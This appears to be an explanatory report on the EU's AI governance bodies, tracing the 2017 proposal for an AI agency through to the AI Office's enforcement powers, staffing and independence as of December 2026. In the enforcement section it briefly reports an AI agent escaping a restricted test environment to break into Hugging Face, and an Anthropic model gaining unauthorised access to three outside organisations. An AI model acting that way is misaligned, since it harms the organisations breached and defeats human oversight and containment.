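EU case law made it harder to give such powers to an agency. The rule dates from the 1958 *Meroni* judgment. The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two bodies under Belgian private law run a scheme to equalise scrap metal prices, and Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged the levies it had to pay. The Court of Justice held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if it can supervise their use, but not a wide discretion that amounts to making policy, because that would transfer responsibility to a body that the treaties had not made responsible.

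The Court relaxed the rule in 2014, in a case about short selling, the practice of selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. EU legislators had allowed the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency, to restrict short selling in emergencies. The Court rejected the United Kingdom's argument that this gave ESMA too much discretion. ESMA could act only if a threat to financial markets or the stability of the financial system crossed borders and national authorities had not dealt with it adequately. It had to consult other bodies first, its measures were temporary, and the courts could review them.

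Legislators could thus have given an AI agency similar powers, but they would have had to define the conditions closely. This is difficult for general-purpose models, because experts disagree on how to judge whether a model poses a risk to society as a whole and whether its maker has done enough to reduce that risk. The Commission, as an EU institution, can make such judgements directly under the Act.

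But the case law does not rule out an agency that supervises companies. ESMA supervises credit rating agencies and can fine them. In 2024 Parliament and the Council created an anti-money-laundering authority that will directly supervise some of the riskiest financial firms.

### Why the Commission got the job

The legislators gave one reason in the recitals of the AI Act for having the Commission supervise general-purpose models, which was to make the best use of expertise concentrated at EU level. This explains why they did not leave supervision to the 27 national authorities, but not why they chose the Commission over an agency, which would have concentrated expertise just as well. The other explanations are partly or wholly inference.

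Speed is probably the most important reason the agency became an office inside the Commission. The Commission created the office less than seven weeks after the deal on the AI Act, before Parliament and the Council had formally adopted it. The obligations for general-purpose models were due to apply from August 2025. By comparison, the Commission proposed the anti-money-laundering authority in July 2021, the founding regulation followed in May 2024, and direct supervision was to start only in 2028. SHERPA had already recommended starting an AI agency as soon as possible, even as a pilot.

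Members had objected to the cost of an agency in 2017, and Voss did so again in 2021. It is less clear how much cost mattered in December 2023. Engineers cost no less in a Commission department than in an agency, but a department can share a legal service, buildings and management with the rest of the Commission.

The Council's position clearly shows that member states wanted to keep enforcement, and national authorities did keep most of it. This motive explains the limits of the AI Office better than it explains why the office was placed in the Commission. Under Parliament's proposal, national authorities would have controlled the office through its management board, whereas they have no vote on how the Commission supervises general-purpose models.

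The *Meroni* limits on delegation may have mattered most at the end of the negotiations. They would hardly have affected the office Parliament proposed, which would mainly have advised and coordinated. Once the negotiators wanted a central supervisor that could investigate and impose fines, the Commission was the legally safer choice. It had also just gained similar powers over very large online platforms under the Digital Services Act of 2022.

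### Independence

The main argument for an agency was that the Commission has interests in AI besides enforcing the rules. Under the January decision, the office is to enforce the AI Act and also contribute to policies that help the economy benefit from AI. An official who finds a serious fault in a European company's model may have colleagues who are trying to help that company grow. The EU's data protection authorities made a related point about the board in June 2021, when they objected to the Commission's dominant role and called for a body free of political influence. Evas likewise considered strong independent supervision a key reason for the success of the EU's data protection law.

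Defenders of the Commission can answer that it has for decades fined some of the world's largest companies under competition law while also promoting European industry. The treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from governments, and companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in court. The data protection example is also imperfect, because its independent authorities are national, and critics have often called them slow to act on cross-border complaints.

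Competition law is more settled, though. The Commission can draw on decades of judgments when it decides whether a company has abused its market power, but in 2024 no court had ruled on what counts as adequate testing of a general-purpose model. This left more to the Commission's discretion, so political pressure could have more influence. An agency director with a fixed term might have resisted that pressure better than a department that answers to a commissioner.

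Yet an agency would have been independent mainly of the Commission. National authorities would have held all the votes in the office Parliament proposed, and their governments had interests too. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for the most capable general-purpose models and proposed codes of conduct instead. France and Germany each had a promising young company building such models.

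## What the EU's AI bodies do now, compared with the 2017 proposal

As of December 2026, the bodies that apply the AI Act are the AI Office, the AI Board, a scientific panel, an advisory forum and authorities in the 27 member states. The AI Office is closest to the agency Parliament wanted, because it employs technical specialists and publishes guidance. It can also investigate companies, a power Delvaux never proposed.

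### The AI Office

The AI Office is part of the Commission's digital department and has six units and two advisers, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*. One unit handles regulation and compliance, and another AI safety. The other four deal with research in AI and robotics, innovation policy, AI for social good, and AI in health.

The office had 145 staff in July 2026, according to Commission figures in Soares (2026), *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. This is slightly more than the 140 planned when the AI Act was new, according to KAN's *European AI Office*. The compliance team had 34 people and the safety team 38, so about half the staff worked on something other than supervision.

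The European Commission funds the AI Office through its own budget and gives no separate figure for it on the office's page. Since July 2026 the AI Act has required "adequate resources" for the office, but this does not change the annual budget procedure, so it guarantees no particular sum.

### Powers over general-purpose models

Since August 2025, companies that make general-purpose AI models have been legally required to document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Makers of the most advanced models must also deal with risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. The European Commission could not enforce these obligations until 2 August 2026, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

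The European Commission, through its AI Office, can now ask a company for documents and information about its general-purpose AI model. If the answers are inadequate, it can demand access to the model and evaluate it. It can then order the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

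Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Soares lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta did not sign, but the Act's obligations still apply to it.

### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer, dates them to 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He probably saw the letters, because his firm represents model makers in the EU. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) dates them to 1 September, but that seems to be the day the Commission confirmed them to the press, as *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports.

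Some questions were about the safety of the most advanced models, and others were about copyright and transparency. TIC's en la Web reports that the copyright questions were aimed especially at companies that had not joined voluntary talks with the office or had not published a training summary.

Two incidents that summer made the safety questions urgent. In July an AI agent running on two OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for AI developers. A recent Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

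Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in October that the office had asked about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the office wrote to the two companies because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. It is unclear whether these letters were new or part of the August round. None of these accounts mentions a fine, a recall or a formal finding that a company broke the law.

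The office may not be able to take the Hugging Face case much further. The AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, as the New York Times pointed out in an article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). An independent agency enforcing the same law would have had the same difficulty. The agency proposed in 2017 could have studied the break-in whether or not the Act applied, but it would have had to rely on what OpenAI chose to disclose.

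### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The AI Act distinguishes between models and systems. ChatGPT, for example, is a system, and it runs on models that OpenAI also builds. The original Act let the AI Office supervise a system if the same company had made the underlying model, but did not specify whether national authorities could act as well.

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the AI Act. Under the proposal, the AI Office alone would have supervised AI systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's own provider, along with AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. The Commission would have defined the office's enforcement powers later, in a separate legal act.

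Parliament and the Council accepted most of the larger remit but wrote the powers into the law themselves. The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has been in force since 27 July 2026. The office's new powers have applied since 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

The adopted law extends the AI Office's supervision to systems made by another company in the same group as the model's maker. It leaves several areas to national authorities, including critical infrastructure, the courts, and systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide. The AI Office supervises a chatbot that Google offers on its own model, but if a Spanish retailer builds a chatbot on Google's model, the Spanish authorities supervise the chatbot and the AI Office supervises only the model.

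For systems in its remit, the office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. It can make a company's promises legally binding and impose daily penalties if the company breaks them. National authorities that suspect a breach can ask the office to investigate, and the office must tell them within four months whether it will act. These powers are much stronger than any Parliament proposed for an EU body in 2017, 2020 or 2023.

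The Omnibus also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Commission had proposed tying the length of the delay to the readiness of technical standards, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The adopted law instead sets fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The legislators blamed the delay on late standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

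### The Board, the panel, the forum and the national authorities

The AI Board, which has a representative from each member state, coordinates the national authorities and pools their technical and regulatory knowledge. The Commission must consult the Board before asking Europe's standards organisations for new AI standards, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The Board's advice does not bind the Commission.

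The scientific panel has 60 independent experts and can alert the AI Office to a model that may pose a systemic risk. It first met in the summer of 2026, two years after the AI Act entered into force. Member states can call on the panel's experts to help with enforcement, though they may have to pay. The advisory forum represents industry, start-ups, universities, think tanks and civil society, and gives the Board and the Commission technical advice.

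National authorities are still responsible for most enforcement of the Act, but many governments have been slow to set them up. Each government had to name a single contact point by August 2025. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission they had done so, according to Gao (高, 2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai.

### The comparison

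| Feature | Proposed agency, 2017 | EU bodies, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise for public authorities | Technical, ethical and regulatory advice from the agency's own staff | Shared knowledge in the AI Board; scientific panel for help with enforcement; guidelines from the AI Office |
| Monitoring across sectors | Robotic applications in all sectors | AI Office for general-purpose models; national authorities for most systems; a planned AI Observatory for trends |
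| Standards and best practice | Identify standards for best practice | Standards organisations write standards at the Commission's request; AI Office organises codes of practice |
| Recommending rules | Recommend regulatory measures "where appropriate" | AI Board advises; the Commission proposes laws and can amend some details of the AI Act itself |
| Ethical advice | Ethical experts on the staff; new principles | No dedicated body under the Act; civil society in the advisory forum; national fundamental rights bodies can obtain documents |
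| Annual reporting to Parliament | Yearly report on robotics and any action needed | Yearly findings from the Commission on whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices |
| Registration | Possible manager of a register of advanced robots | Commission database of high-risk AI systems in listed uses |
| Enforcement | None | Information requests, evaluations, inspections, recalls and fines |
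| Independence from the Commission | Separate body with its own budget and staff | AI Office is part of the Commission; Board members represent their governments; panel experts are independent |
| Coverage of physical robots | Main subject | Mostly product-safety law and national authorities; the AI Office covers general-purpose models inside robots |

The largest difference is the power to enforce, which also affects advice. An advisory agency would have depended on companies' goodwill for information. The AI Office can fine a model maker for misleading answers, so its information should be more reliable. But companies may be less open with an investigator than with an adviser. Mätzler found the office's approach very cooperative before August, but that cooperation may be harder to sustain now that an answer can lead to a penalty.

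The AI Office has no legal standing apart from the Commission, so it cannot take the Commission to court, defend its own budget before Parliament or publish a decision that the commissioners oppose. An agency director could have done at least some of this.

Dividing expertise among several bodies most affects authorities that do not enforce the AI Act. A market surveillance authority in Vienna can put a question to the Board, the AI Office or the scientific panel. The Italian health ministry, which wants advice on care-home residents growing attached to robots, has no obvious body to ask. The panel's experts help member states enforce the Act, but a resident's distress at a robot's absence probably does not breach it. No EU body has taken on the proposed agency's task of advising such authorities.

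### Robots and registration

Product-safety law still governs most physical robots. The Danish firm's lifting robot would fall mainly under the EU's machinery law, or under its medical devices law if the firm sells the robot for a medical purpose. A new Machinery Regulation replaces the old directive in January 2027. National market surveillance authorities check machines already on sale and can take dangerous ones off the market. EASA and the national aviation authorities oversee drones under aviation law, and driverless cars need approval from vehicle authorities.

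The Omnibus moved robots further from the AI Act. Machinery with high-risk AI would have had to meet the Act's requirements directly, but under the adopted text the Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The legislators wanted to spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of rules. This answers the old objection about duplication but keeps knowledge of robots in the machinery sector, whereas Delvaux wanted specialists who could compare machines across sectors.

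When a robot is covered by such product law, the AI Office supervises only the general-purpose model that controls it, not the robot's AI system, even if one company made both the robot and the model. If the lifting robot dropped a resident in Munich, German authorities and courts would still deal with the machine and the compensation. But if the cause was a fault in the underlying model that could affect other products, the AI Office could now demand the model's documents and order the company to correct it, whereas the proposed agency could only have recommended a correction.

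Providers must register high-risk AI systems in listed uses, such as credit scoring, hiring and education, in the AI Act's database before putting them on the market. Each entry describes a type of system and its maker, not where individual machines are. Robots that are high-risk only because of product-safety law need no entry. The database would therefore not help anyone find other robots of the same type. It does cover software that decides who gets a loan, which barely fitted the 2017 definition of a smart robot.

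Much of the database is open to the public, but it probably contains little so far, because the high-risk rules for the listed uses do not start until December 2027.

The Commission also wanted to shrink the register. Some systems fall within a listed use but escape the high-risk rules because their makers judge that they pose no significant risk. The 2025 proposal would have ended the duty to register these systems. The legislators kept the duty, saying registration "remains crucial" for market surveillance and public accountability, but shortened the entry. It no longer includes a summary of why the company considers the system exempt or a list of the countries where the system is sold. National authorities can still ask for the company's full assessment, but outsiders will find it harder to spot a doubtful exemption.

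### Staff, expertise and independence

Critics of the AI Office have mostly complained that it is too small. Chloé Touzet, policy lead at the non-profit SaferAI, told Soares that only about 35 people worked on enforcement and that they should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That number matches the compliance team alone, and adding the safety team brings the total to 72. The office is still small for the task. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for general-purpose models alone by 2030, according to Lawfare.

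The Commission has asked for 38 more posts in the 2027 budget. If it got all 38 and assigned them to the compliance and safety teams, the two teams would have 110 people in total, a large increase but still well short of Pour Demain's target.

After the news about Mythos, an Anthropic model, a member of Parliament asked whether the EU could enforce its rules on advanced models. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Virkkunen defended the office's technical capacity in reply. Virkkunen pointed out that from August companies would have to answer requests for information and, where necessary, give access to their models. The cybersecurity agency ENISA also supports the Commission's digital department, and Anthropic had offered it access to Mythos. In 2020, Melchior had named ENISA as a body that could take on the EU's work on AI, and it now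 does a small part of that work.

The Commission has also sought expertise outside its own staff, appointing Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as the office's lead scientific adviser. It has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers inside AI companies, which could matter more than a few extra engineers because employees are likely to know about an incident before any regulator does. Gao reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's rapporteurs for the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post.

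There is less evidence on independence. The New York Times reported in September that the commissioners had yet to decide whether to tighten regulation, given the economic and geopolitical consequences if other countries did not follow. It also found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the AI Act's implementation. President Trump had threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price" after the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under another digital law. The commissioners therefore have to consider a trade dispute with the United States while their department investigates American AI companies. This is the conflict of interest that supporters of an agency had feared. Still, the Commission announced the Google fine, and none of these reports shows that anyone interfered with an AI case.

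### Calls for new bodies

Most of this criticism concerns the office's resources and how it uses its powers, and changing its legal form would not necessarily improve either. Voss, who opposed an agency in 2020 and 2021, now says the Commission's working methods are too slow to keep pace with AI. According to Uuk, he said in a podcast that enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he would like. He also thinks the EU has neglected liability for AI, the main subject of the 2017 resolution.

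In 2026, 45 members of Parliament asked for a permanent parliamentary committee on AI and robotics. The *Request for the Establishment of a Standing Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (Guzenina, Picierno, Negrescu and colleagues, 2026) argued that AI affects every policy area and that Parliament needed one place to monitor it systematically and help keep the rules up to date. These tasks resemble the proposed agency's, and two of the signatories, Negrescu and Tamburrano, had spoken in the 2017 debate. A committee would cost far less than an agency and could question the Commission in public, but its members would be politicians with many other duties, so they would still need technical advice from others.

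Virkkunen is seeking an international agreement on AI security, and the EU has backed a plan led by Finland and Norway for an international body to monitor AI safety. Such a body could track incidents that cross the EU's borders, as both of the summer's incidents apparently did. However, the United States opposes international regulation.

The AI Act leaves open the possibility of an EU agency. By August 2028 the Commission must evaluate whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources. By August 2029 it must report to Parliament and the Council on how enforcement is organised, including whether an EU agency is needed to fix any shortcomings. Because the AI Office is part of the Commission, the Commission will be the first to judge whether an agency should take over work from one of its own departments.
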